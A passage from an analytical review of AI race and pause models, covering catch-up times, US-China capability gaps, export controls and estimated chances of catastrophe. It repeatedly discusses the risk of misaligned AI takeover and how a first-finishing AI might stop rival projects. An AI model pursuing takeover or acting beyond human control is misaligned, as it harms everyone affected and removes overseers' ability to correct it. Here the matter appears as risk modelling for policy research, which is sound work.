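A small extension of the model shows where the balance lies. Suppose a pause costs the leader an amount L of its lead, but teaches it how to make its AI safer by Z without giving up any more speed. If the leader then chooses further precautions s, the follower undercuts it when

s − (Δ − L) > (1 − e)(s + Z).

Rearranging gives a maximum of (Δ − L + Z)/e for the leader's total safety, s + Z. At any level of enmity, the pause makes the leader safer if Z is greater than L, unless the leader is already completely safe. At full enmity, with a lead of 0.3 and a pause that shortens it by 0.1, the risk of disaster rises from 70 to 80 percent if the leader learns nothing (Z = 0). The risk stays at 70 percent if Z is 0.1 and falls to 60 percent if Z is 0.2.

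The test is strict because a leader that does not pause keeps its lead and can use it to take precautions at the end of the race. A pause therefore has to add more safety than using the same lead later would. The test is easier for a company that would never have used its lead for safety, since any Z above zero is then a gain.

How much a developer learns about safety during a pause depends on which research continues. Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the compute spent on it. Under the compute shares given earlier, halting capability research raises safety's share from 5 to 55 percent. By Gan's formula, this eleven-fold increase makes safety learning only about 2.2 times as fast, while halting all research leaves it at half its ordinary speed. The lead lost also varies, because a follower slows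 down when it has less to copy.

Whether a leader slows down also depends on how it expects its rival to respond. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the leader slows to the pace at which safety advances and the follower catches up. If the follower then slows too, both firms stay safe indefinitely. If the follower keeps racing, the leader has lost its whole lead for a short period of safety and starts racing again. Its payoff is then about 1.5 percent lower than if it had raced from the start, so a leader that expects this response will not slow down. When the hazard is high enough, however, a brief slowdown gives the leader a higher payoff even if the rival never slows.

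### When luck decides the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption for a race between two states. If each state's performance k is its capability minus its safety, the first state wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)].

The decisiveness of the race, m, determines how much a performance advantage raises the chance of winning. An advantage of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, a 73 percent chance when m is 10, and near certainty when m is 100. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e as m grows without limit, so the original model is a special case. As m approaches zero, both states choose complete safety, because reducing safety hardly improves their chances of winning. A narrower lead therefore reduces the leader's safety only slightly when luck mostly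 decides the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as the technology becomes better understood. When work on the atomic bomb began, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was possible and of how to build one, and the United States was spending heavily to speed up the work. If AI follows the same course, losing the same amount of lead will do more harm near the end of the race than at the start.

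Learning a rival's capability can raise or lower safety. States that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut their precautions sharply. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, the second effect is stronger only when m is above about 6. Below that, secrecy is more dangerous than openness, because a state that thinks it is weak takes risks without knowing whether it needs to.

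The missile race of the 1950s shows how this can happen. The Soviet Union exaggerated its missile force, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The space race shows the opposite danger. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed that the Soviets were slightly ahead, and the Americans sped up a satellite programme that they had not treated as urgent. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because they were chosen to fit it. They do suggest that a leader should consider what its pause will reveal. Showing a rival that it has nearly caught up is most dangerous when a small advantage is enough to win.

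The same study also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so both are less cautious. This raises the risk of disaster regardless of what the states know about each other.

### Followers that cut corners

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger comes from a leader with a follower close behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds cases in which the follower is more dangerous than the leader and becomes safer by catching up.

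Their model has two states whose knowledge of a technology grows by chance through three levels. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The weaker version is less likely to win but also less likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the third level can deploy safely. Both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

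In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if the states are only moderately hostile or the follower is not very capable, the follower doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. Once it has caught up, both states usually deploy a weaker version, and the shared risk is higher than when one state was ahead. As in the older model, a smaller lead means more danger.

The result reverses when hostility is high and the follower's technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning. The follower then gambles on its most powerful version while it is behind. The leader may also deploy sooner, to end the race before that gamble causes a disaster. If the follower catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so it takes less risk. A pause that lets such a follower catch up would make both states safer.

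This would be hard to rely on in practice. The model compares a clear gap with an exact tie, and Stafford and colleagues warn that a follower too far behind to compete becomes more reckless as it starts to catch up. So a pause that closes only part of the gap could turn a harmless follower into a dangerous one. Also, when there is more than one equilibrium, their results describe the least dangerous one.

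The draft also describes a risk for a leader that hopes to make up for lost lead by sharing safety research, which is that states may use a technology more aggressively when it becomes safer. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, the follower can hold back while it is behind, and above 20 percent the leader can hold back too. Research that lowered the risk from 18 to 16 percent could therefore make an eventual disaster more likely.

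The same offset appears in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Suppose the leader publishes research that makes both teams' AI safer by 0.1 without slowing either team. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's total safety stays at 0.6, because it must drop 0.1 of its other precautions to keep the follower from overtaking it by cutting its own. At full enmity, the leader's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.4, because the follower has no precautions left to drop. Stafford and colleagues also find that safety advances are more likely to reduce overall risk when enmity is high.

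*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence on how people behave in such races, from an experiment in which 338 participants played a repeated game in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players often chose the unsafe option even when that risk could reach 90 percent. They chose it more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead, and were especially likely to choose it after their opponent had.

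The evidence for an effect of race position is weak. The researchers looked for it only after the data failed to support their preregistered hypotheses, and it was statistically significant in only one of their two full analyses. Being ahead also restrained players only in pairs where both had just chosen safely. In the experiment, setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

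## How long can a leader stop before it is overtaken?

How much of its lead a pausing developer loses depends on how fast the follower advances once the leader stops. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan gives the follower two sources of progress. Its own research adds an amount of capability, a, each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the capability gap G each month. The follower's speed is

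a + δG.

When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at this speed. If a is constant and the gap starts at G₀, then after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × exp(−δt) − a/δ.

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time, the number of months the leader can stand still before the follower draws level:

T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

The ratio u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops.

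The catch-up time is longer than the raw lead because diffusion fades as the gap closes, until only the follower's own research moves it forward. A follower that had been keeping pace with the leader was moving at a + δG₀, so the raw lead is G₀/(a + δG₀) months. The catch-up time divided by the raw lead is (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u, which equals 1 without diffusion and rises with u.

In an invented example, the leader is 6 units ahead and the follower gains 1 unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. The raw lead is therefore six months. The table shows what happens after the leader stops.

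| Months into the pause | Gap | Gain per month from own research | Gain per month from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The follower covers about two thirds of the distance in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

Gan's calibrated case has the same six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time, but compute grows and more capable AI speeds up research. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and accounts for about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

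The 81 percent diffusion share is the value that makes a six-month lead consistent with a 12-month catch-up time, not a measurement, so it cannot serve as evidence for the 12 months. Both the lead and the catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, which gives a range of about four to eight months for the American lead over China. In the constant-speed formula, a 12-month catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94 percent if the raw lead is four months, 80 percent if it is six and 58 percent if it is eight.

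### Followers that do their own research

For the same raw lead, a follower that copies less catches up sooner. Gan varies the mix while keeping the follower six months behind.

| Share of initial progress from diffusion | Follower's own research, relative to the leader's full speed | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| None, follower keeps pace | 0.71 | 6.0 |
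| None, follower has equal compute | 1.00 | 4.4 |

Without diffusion, the catch-up time for a pause at the start of the takeoff period is

T = ln[1 + (1 − exp(−γL))/κ]/γ,

where L is the raw lead in months, κ is the follower's research capacity as a fraction of the leader's, and γ is the monthly growth of research capacity, about 0.058, which doubles it every year. Research capacity rises with the square root of compute. A follower that keeps pace six months behind needs the capacity the leader had six months ago, which is 0.71 of what the leader has now and takes half its compute. It catches up in exactly six months. A follower with as much compute as the leader takes only 4.4 months, because it was already gaining when the leader stopped.

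The calibrated follower is much weaker than either. Its own research is worth what the leader could do with 1.7 percent of its compute. To tell whether it has a year or half a year, a leader therefore needs to know how much of its rival's progress would continue without it.

### Slowing down without losing the lead

A leader can also slow to a steady speed v instead of stopping. The gap then changes by v − a − δG each month and moves towards (v − a)/δ. If the leader moves at least as fast as the follower's own research (v ≥ a), the gap never reaches zero. If v is smaller than a, the follower eventually overtakes the leader, unless the leader finishes first.

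A leader that slows down may stay ahead, but it shortens the full pause it could take later without being overtaken. In the invented example, a leader that drops to half speed stays ahead forever, but its lead shrinks from 6 units towards 2.25. At the outset, it could stop for 12 months before the follower drew level. After a year at half speed, it could stop for about eight months, and this eventually falls to about seven. If the leader instead drops to a tenth of its speed, which is slower than the follower's own research, the follower overtakes it after about 16 months.

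In Gan's calibration, the leader needs little research to avoid being overtaken. When the leader and follower are level, diffusion stops and AI helps both with research equally, so the leader only has to match the follower's own research, which runs at 0.131 times the leader's full-speed pace. Because pace rises with the square root of compute, this takes 0.131², or 1.7 percent, of the leader's usual research compute. Research usually gets half of the leader's compute, so the minimum is about 0.86 percent of the total.

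If the leader spends 0.5 percent of its compute on research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. At 0.85 percent, just under the floor, the follower draws level at month 46.9, just as the leader completes its takeoff period. At the floor, the leader has almost no lead left by the end. Its catch-up time never falls below 2.9 months if it spends 2.5 percent, or below 4.5 months if it spends 5 percent. Even for a leader at full speed, catch-up time drops to 9.9 months.

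The floor is low because the follower is weak. The same calculation gives a floor of about 9 percent of compute against the follower in the table that gets 41 percent of its progress from diffusion. Against a follower that keeps pace on its own, the floor is 25 percent, which is half the leader's usual research share. If a rival has equal compute, the leader can be sure of keeping its lead only by continuing at full speed.

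### Falling behind and still finishing first

A leader that pauses long enough to be overtaken can still win the race. Gan gives a case in which the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower keeps going. The follower passes it after 12 months, but the leader completes the takeoff period first, at month 39.6.

Once the follower is in front, it has nobody to copy. Under Gan's equations, its own research would not get it to the end of the takeoff period until about month 48. Meanwhile, the leader's compute doubles every six months, so by the end of the pause it has 64 times as much as it started with. With that much compute, its research takes it through the whole takeoff period in 3.6 months. The model understates the leader's recovery in one respect, because knowledge flows only from the original leader to the original follower, and the paused developer learns nothing from the rival that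 passed it.

This result depends heavily on the paused developer adding chips as fast as it would have without the pause. Gan takes compute growth as given and acknowledges that slowing down can change the incentive to invest. A company with three-year-old models might struggle to pay for 64 times the compute. The follower also has the most capable AI in the world for about two years, and might use it to gain an advantage the leader cannot win back. Whether a pause can safely outlast the catch-up time therefore depends on whether power comes from being ahead at any point or from finishing first.

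### How large are current leads?

Several groups have estimated how far Chinese models trail American ones, and how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index, which Edwards and Emberson (2026) used to compare open and closed models in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), compared 35 models on 16 benchmarks when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports estimates by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports one by Mozilla.

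| Comparison | Gap in months | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 | Since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | 8 | April 2026 | CAISI |
| Open and closed models | 4 on average | January to May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson |
| Open and closed models | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 | By mid-2026 | The Decoder |
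| Chinese open-weight and American models | 4 | September 2026 | Tom's Hardware |

Gan's six months is a reasonable middle value for the United States and China, but the gaps Epoch AI has measured since 2023 vary widely. If the catch-up time is about twice the raw lead, as in the calibration, those gaps would have allowed pauses of eight months to more than two years.

Estimates also differ because the gap depends on what the tests measure. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked about two months behind. CAISI estimated eight months, using a list of tests that it fixed in advance and that included some no developer had seen. On a public test of graduate-level science, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. On CAISI's unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored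 78 percent.

The same thing happened in July with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best public American models at front-end coding in tests by the evaluator Arena. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave the results of a joint British and American test of its hacking ability. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts at writing attack code, it never took full control of the target program, while the best American models did in about 20. A government worried about dangerous capabilities should put more weight on the hacking results than on the coding results.

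Performance gaps given as percentages are even harder to use for estimating how long a leader can stop, because they don't measure time. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives a difference of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models, and in October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. When every leading model answers nearly all test questions correctly, a lead of many months can appear as a gap of only a few points.

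The evidence for individual companies is much thinner. In April 2026, the technology website Tech Jack Solutions listed Epoch AI index scores of 158 for OpenAI's best model, 157 for Google's, 156 for Anthropic's and 155 for Alibaba's. Edwards and Emberson found that a four-month lag corresponded to about 8 points, so the three American companies were perhaps within a month of each other. But only Anthropic's score was confirmed, and all four models are now out of date. Alibaba's score would also put China less than two months behind, which is closer than Epoch AI has ever measured.

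If the leading company is roughly a month ahead, it can pause alone for very little time before a rival catches up. The year in Gan's calibration does not apply to its closest rivals, because they have comparable resources and do their own research. For a one-month lead over a rival with equal compute and no diffusion, the formula gives a catch-up time of slightly under a month. A pause that binds every American company could last much longer before a Chinese developer caught up.

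### Public gaps and internal gaps

CAISI and the rankings that companies cite compare released models, but a pause has to hold back the models inside companies. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, told TIME that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have." The real gap is the public gap plus the time the leader keeps a finished model to itself, minus the time the follower keeps its own. If American companies held models back for four months and Chinese companies released theirs at once, a public gap of eight months would mean a real gap of twelve. If Chinese companies held models back for longer than American ones, the real gap would be smaller than the public gap.

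Keeping a model unreleased may also protect a lead, because rivals cannot distil a model they cannot query. They could still steal it, which would end even a large lead. The AI Futures Project judges that American companies are far from secure against state-backed thieves, so China might get superhuman AI right after they do.

Release dates add noise to estimates of a leader's lead. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 points out that companies release models every few weeks or months, so visible progress comes in jumps. A follower that improves steadily but releases every six months seems to fall further behind between releases and then suddenly catch up.

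The same essay distinguishes the raw lead, which measures how far behind the follower has been, from the time the follower will need to match what the leader has today. Estimating that time requires assumptions about compute, talent and how much new AI speeds up research. A pause makes the estimate harder because in every historical case the leader kept moving and the follower could keep copying new work. Records of past gaps can therefore support the six-month figure in Gan's calibration but cannot be used to test the 12-month figure.

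### What lengthens a lead?

A leader can gain time by slowing the follower's own research, for instance by restricting its access to chips, or by reducing diffusion, for instance by protecting the leader's models against theft and distillation. For small changes, Gan calculates that cutting the follower's own research by 1 percent adds 1 percent of the raw lead to the catch-up time, while cutting diffusion by 1 percent adds 1 percent of the difference between the catch-up time and the raw lead. If the catch-up time is 12 months and the raw lead is six, a 10 percent cut in either adds about 0.6 months. Better security adds no time against a follower that copies nothing, because the catch-up time then equals the raw lead.

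Larger changes in the full calibration give the following catch-up times.

| Change | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Follower's research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 |
| Follower's own research is 25 percent slower | 13.5 |
| Diffusion is half as fast | 14.9 |

Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months rather than doubling the time, because the slow last stretch already depends mainly on the follower's own research. The changes in the table differ in size, and Gan does not model their cost or feasibility, so the table does not show that security is a better investment than chip controls.

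The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States might end up with a larger lead at superhuman capability levels if it paused and used the time to protect its models from theft. The benefit would come later, when the models were more valuable to steal.

Chip controls have slowed China, but it still produces strong models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that controls can hold back a whole ecosystem more easily than a single training run, and that American officials repeatedly took months to close known gaps in the rules. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Kyle Chan said China's best models were several months or more behind and attributed the country's limited compute to both the controls and a shortage of capital.

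Smuggling and rented computing power weaken export controls on chips. According to The Decoder, an Anthropic policy paper cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total compute at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026. Anthropic adds that Chinese companies also use American chips that are smuggled in or housed in foreign data centres. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants stricter controls, so its account is not neutral. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

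In November 2026 the United States began to restrict both of the follower's sources of progress, chips and distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes a new Commerce Department rule and American companies' efforts to stop distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports delays at Z.ai and DeepSeek. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a headline estimate of a gap of up to nine months, only slightly more than CAISI measured in the spring.

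Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to sources quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release still brought the same improvement, the company's progress would slow by at least half. That is hard to reconcile with Gan's calibration, in which the follower's own research supplies only 19 percent of its initial progress, so losing all of that research would at first slow the follower by less than a fifth. Losing chips may also slow copying, because training on another model's output takes compute. But if the slowdown Moonshot expects would come mostly from losing its own research, the longest American developers could safely have paused is less than a year.

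## How much does one side's pause change the chance of catastrophe?

In Gan's calibration, a leader that spends its whole 12-month catch-up time on safety research lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent. These figures assume all danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff period. If the follower stays dangerous until it completes its own takeoff period, the same pause lowers the chance only from 99 to 94 percent. All four numbers depend on inputs that nobody has measured.

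### How a pause makes the leader safer

The leader's stock of safety knowledge, S, multiplies its hazard by exp(−S). At the ordinary rate of research, S grows by 0.086 a month (the safety yield, σ). If the leader moves all its capability research into safety, S grows about 2.2 times as fast, and a year of this cuts the hazard at any given capability level to about 11 percent of what it would otherwise be. If all compute goes to customers instead, a year cuts the hazard only to about 60 percent.

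The follower builds safety knowledge at half the leader's ordinary rate. Its hazard is zero until its AI automates machine-learning engineering. From then on, it faces the same dangers as the leader at each capability level but has less safety knowledge to reduce them.

In Gan's model, a pause at the start of the takeoff period adds little risk because the state hazard there is only 0.24 percent a month. The hazard starts low because Gan assumes that three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale, which the leader crosses in about three months.

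The leader loses part of the pause's benefit when it restarts. Its compute keeps growing during the pause, so after a year it has twice its original research capacity and completes the takeoff period in 11 months instead of 18. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* finds that a year's pause at the start therefore delays the end of takeoff by only 5.2 months. The shorter takeoff also leaves the leader less time to learn. By the model's equations, a leader that learned nothing during the pause would raise its own risk from 75 to about 87 percent. To keep that risk at 75 percent, it has to learn as much during the pause as it ordinarily would in four and a half months. If it moves all capability research into safety, it learns more than five times that amount, and its own risk falls to about 20 percent.

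The AI Futures Project similarly warns that compute left unused for capabilities under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves.

### Where the inputs come from

The main risk figures are judgements from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*. The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and about how hard it is to make AI do what its developers intend, and offers the numbers "for the sake of example". In the example, a full-speed takeoff period carries a 75 percent risk of irreversible AI takeover. A safety-case regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, reduces that risk to around 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China.

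Gan uses the 40 percent to set the safety yield. The calibration imagines a leader that stops for 12 months at the start, continues safety research at the ordinary rate, adds no compute and then resumes. The yield is the value of σ that brings this leader's risk down to 40 percent. In cumulative hazard, with rounded numbers, the equation is

0.51 = 0.02 + 1.39 × exp(−12σ).

The left side corresponds to a 40 percent risk. On the right, 0.02 is the state hazard during the pause, and 1.39 is the hazard of a full-speed takeoff period before the year's research reduces it.

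The calibration therefore assumes that a year's delay cuts the leader's risk from 75 to 40 percent. The model can show how a rival changes that gain, but it isn't evidence that the gain exists. The calibration may also attribute too much of the gain to research. A safety-case regime gives companies reasons to withdraw a misaligned model, choose safer but more expensive designs and spend more on monitoring, and a year's delay alone wouldn't lead them to do these things.

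### Racing, pausing alone and pausing together

The table shows the global chance of catastrophe, in percent, under two assumptions. Under first-arrival closure, all danger ends when the first country finishes, while under independent closure, each country's danger lasts until that country finishes.

| | First-arrival closure | Independent closure |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80 | 99 |
| Leader pauses 12 months, all compute to customers | 71 | 96 |
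| Leader pauses 12 months, safety research continues | 29 | 94 |
| Both pause 12 months | 27 | not given |
| Both pause 24 months | 7 | 79 |
| Both pause 36 months | 2.3 | not given |

Under first-arrival closure, how the leader uses a one-year pause matters more than whether the follower also pauses. If the leader spends the year serving customers, the chance of catastrophe falls by nine percentage points and the leader loses its lead. If it does safety research instead, the chance falls by 51 points. Most of that reduction comes from the leader's own AI, which causes the catastrophe in 67 percent of cases in a race but 19 percent after a pause for safety research. The follower's AI causes it in 13 percent of cases in a race and 10 percent after the same pause.

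If the follower also stops for the year, the total risk falls by only two more points. An agreement helps mainly because it allows a longer pause. The leader can't pause alone for more than 12 months without being overtaken, but two countries that stop together can stay paused for years. A leader that slows its rival's copying can also pause slightly longer. Gan calculates that halving this diffusion would allow a solo pause of 15.2 months and bring the risk down to 18 percent.

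The figures for joint pauses assume that both countries comply to the end. In AI 2040, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to slow down together until 2040. In a comment under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the scenario's team estimates a roughly 50 percent chance that such a deal would dissolve or degrade significantly by then. The team also estimates that a secret project would have about a 10 percent chance of reaching top-expert level undetected.

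### When does the danger end?

Under independent closure, the world has to survive two takeoff periods. After the leader's year of safety research, the risk is about 20 percent in the leader's takeoff period and about 92 percent in the follower's. The chance of surviving both is roughly 0.80 × 0.08, or 6 percent. The leader's pause does little to reduce the follower's risk, because the follower is still learning about safety at half the leader's ordinary rate. The pause helps slightly by giving the follower more time to learn before it reaches the most dangerous levels.

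First-arrival closure removes most of this danger by assumption. It holds only if the first country to finish has its AI under control, that AI can end the danger from every other project, and the country uses it to do so before a rival causes a catastrophe. Gan mentions a defensive intervention as one way this could happen and calls the rule a substantive assumption, not a result of the model.

The chance of such an intervention depends partly on how far ahead the first country is when it finishes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one, could open a decisive gap, but they point out that rivals could hold a leader back with cyberattacks or the threat of them. Whether this would work depends on how AI changes the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity, which nobody yet knows.

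The rule also applies whichever country finishes first, so in the model even a careless follower would end all danger by winning. Because the model counts only catastrophic failures and loss of control, a permanent dictatorship imposed by the winner would count as a safe outcome.

Independent closure also requires three strong assumptions: the follower keeps developing AI at full speed after its rival has systems that surpass every human expert, nobody persuades or forces the follower to stop, and the leader's AI does not protect the world from the follower's mistakes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone, and therefore proposes global enforcement. If that is right, the follower's project remains dangerous even if the leader succeeds, but a leader with far superior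 AI might well be able to stop it.

Under both of Gan's closure rules, a country's danger ends once its AI surpasses top human experts, so neither rule counts the danger of going beyond that level. In the AI 2040 scenario, by contrast, as described in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the world reaches top-expert AI in 2035 and then stops for five years because nobody yet knows how to go further safely.

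If each rule is equally likely to be closer to the truth, the average risk is about 90 percent with racing and about 62 percent if the leader pauses for safety research. The pause might also make first-arrival closure less likely, since a leader that has used up its lead may find it harder to stop a rival close behind. Even if first-arrival closure were certain without the pause, the pause would still lower total risk as long as the chance of closure stayed above about 22 percent.

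### When the follower becomes safer too

Under independent closure, the leader's pause lowers the chance of catastrophe much more if the follower also learns about safety. Gan tests two ways this could happen. In the first, the follower's own safety research is as productive as the leader's ordinary research. In the second, it stays half as productive, but the follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. The table gives the global chance of catastrophe, in percent, under independent closure.

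| | Follower half as productive | Follower equally productive | Follower adopts half of the leader's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 99 | 94 | 94 |
| Leader pauses 12 months, safety research continues | 94 | 62 | 47 |

A pause alone or a safer follower alone lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. Together they lower it to 62 or 47 percent. The last two columns are the same in a race because adopting half of the leader's progress only brings the follower up to the leader's ordinary rate of learning. During a pause, the leader learns more than twice as fast as usual and the follower also gets half of that, so the follower's own risk falls from about 92 percent to about a third.

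A leader that expects its rival to keep developing AI has good reason to publish what it learns. But the AI Futures Project warns that an overly strict requirement to publish could make safety research less useful, because companies would keep their most advanced code and algorithms out of it.

The model assumes that the follower adopts the safety research without changing its speed. But Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that states may use a technology more aggressively once it is safer, which suggests that some of the benefit could disappear. An agreement could instead commit both countries to the same safety research. Gan finds that, under first-arrival closure, this cuts the risk with a 12-month joint pause by 22 percent, from 27 to about 21.

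### Lower risk and slower takeoff

The 75 percent figure is higher than the inputs of some other models. Gan also considers a full-speed risk of 25 percent for the leader alone, which puts the risk from a race between the two countries at 28 percent. Every hazard in the model scales with this input, so the other results follow from those above.

| Leader's own full-speed risk | Closure rule | Both race | Leader pauses 12 months for safety |
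|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | First-arrival | 80 | 29 |
| 75 | Independent | 99 | 94 |
| 25 | First-arrival | 28 | 7 |
| 25 | Independent | about 60 | about 44 |

With the lower input, the pause reduces risk by about 16 percentage points under independent closure, instead of five. In the 75 percent case, the pause cuts the cumulative hazard by roughly two fifths, but the remaining hazard still makes catastrophe very likely. So a one-sided pause is almost useless under independent closure only if AI is extremely dangerous to begin with. With first-arrival closure and the 15 percent risk that Roussel and colleagues use, Gan's equations give a chance of catastrophe of about 17 percent with racing and 4 percent if the leader pauses.

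A slower takeoff weakens every pause, because a year is then a smaller share of the takeoff period. If takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months instead of 18, racing carries an 87 percent chance of catastrophe under first-arrival closure, and the best one-sided pause leaves a 49 percent chance instead of 29. A 24-month joint pause leaves 26 percent instead of 7, and a 36-month joint pause leaves 10 percent instead of 2.3. Gan calls 36 months a slow case. The published forecasts that Gan draws on have medians of 9 to 18 months for the takeoff period, but each also gives at least a one-in-ten chance that it lasts more than 3.6 years.

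### How other estimates compare

Eli Lifland, one of AI 2040's six writers, estimated the risk under several American strategies directly instead of calculating it from a hazard model. Hamamoto reports Lifland's median estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI, and the table shows the corresponding risks of takeover. The takeoff period here runs from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over.

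| Strategy | Takeoff period | Risk of takeover (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 75 |
| Leading company spends some of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 60 |
| Domestic regulation slows American companies | about 1.5 years | 55 |
| Verified international slowdown | about 6 years | 28 |

Lifland ranks racing, one-sided restraint and joint restraint in the same order as Gan's model, but the differences in risk are much smaller. Risk falls by 15 points when a company uses some of its lead to slow down and by 20 points under domestic regulation, compared with 51 points for Gan's one-sided pause under first-arrival closure. Part of the reason is that Lifland's slowdowns are shorter. They are defined as lasting at least one month for the company and at least two months for domestic regulation.

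The difference between the estimates for joint restraint is harder to explain by duration. Lifland's international slowdown lasts for years and still leaves a 28 percent risk, while Gan's 36-month joint pause leaves 2.3 percent. In Gan's model, each further month of research cuts the remaining hazard by the same proportion, however much researchers already know. Three years of research at the pace of the one-sided pause would cut the hazard at a given capability level to about a thousandth of its original level. If the easiest safety problems are solved first, or some can't be solved without more capable models, Gan's risk figures for long pauses are much too low.

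Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but he is confident that the international slowdown is substantially better than the alternatives in the table. Hamamoto reports that the estimates of Lifland's co-authors range from 45 to 90 percent for the risk from racing, and from about 20 to 70 percent for a leading company that uses up some of its lead. Ryan Greenblatt gave the lowest estimate in both cases. His earlier *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) gives estimates ranging from 7 percent with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work to 75 percent with almost no dedicated effort.

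These estimates don't independently confirm Gan's results, because they come from the same small group of people whose example supplied the model's inputs. But they do show how sensitive the results are to those inputs. The AI Futures Project puts the risk under its safety-case regime at 40 percent, whereas a month earlier Lifland put the risk under domestic regulation at 55 percent. If the model's safety yield were set to match the 55 percent estimate, a year of ordinary research would leave 56 percent of the hazard at later capability levels instead of 36 percent. The leader's own risk after a year's pause for safety research would be about 38 percent instead of 20 percent.

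The model also assumes that everything the leader learns from early models protects later ones. If only half of what it learned during the pause carried over, its own risk would be about 49 percent. In both cases, the leader's risk is still well below the 75 percent it would face at full speed. The pause would raise the leader's own risk only if more than four fifths of what it learned were useless for later models.

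## What do rival companies do when one company slows down?

In the calibrated results so far, a follower slows down only because a paused leader leaves it less to copy. But rivals also choose how hard to push, and in models of competing companies, a pause can change that choice in either direction. Rivals might ease off because the company that paused no longer threatens to beat them, or speed up because winning has become easier.

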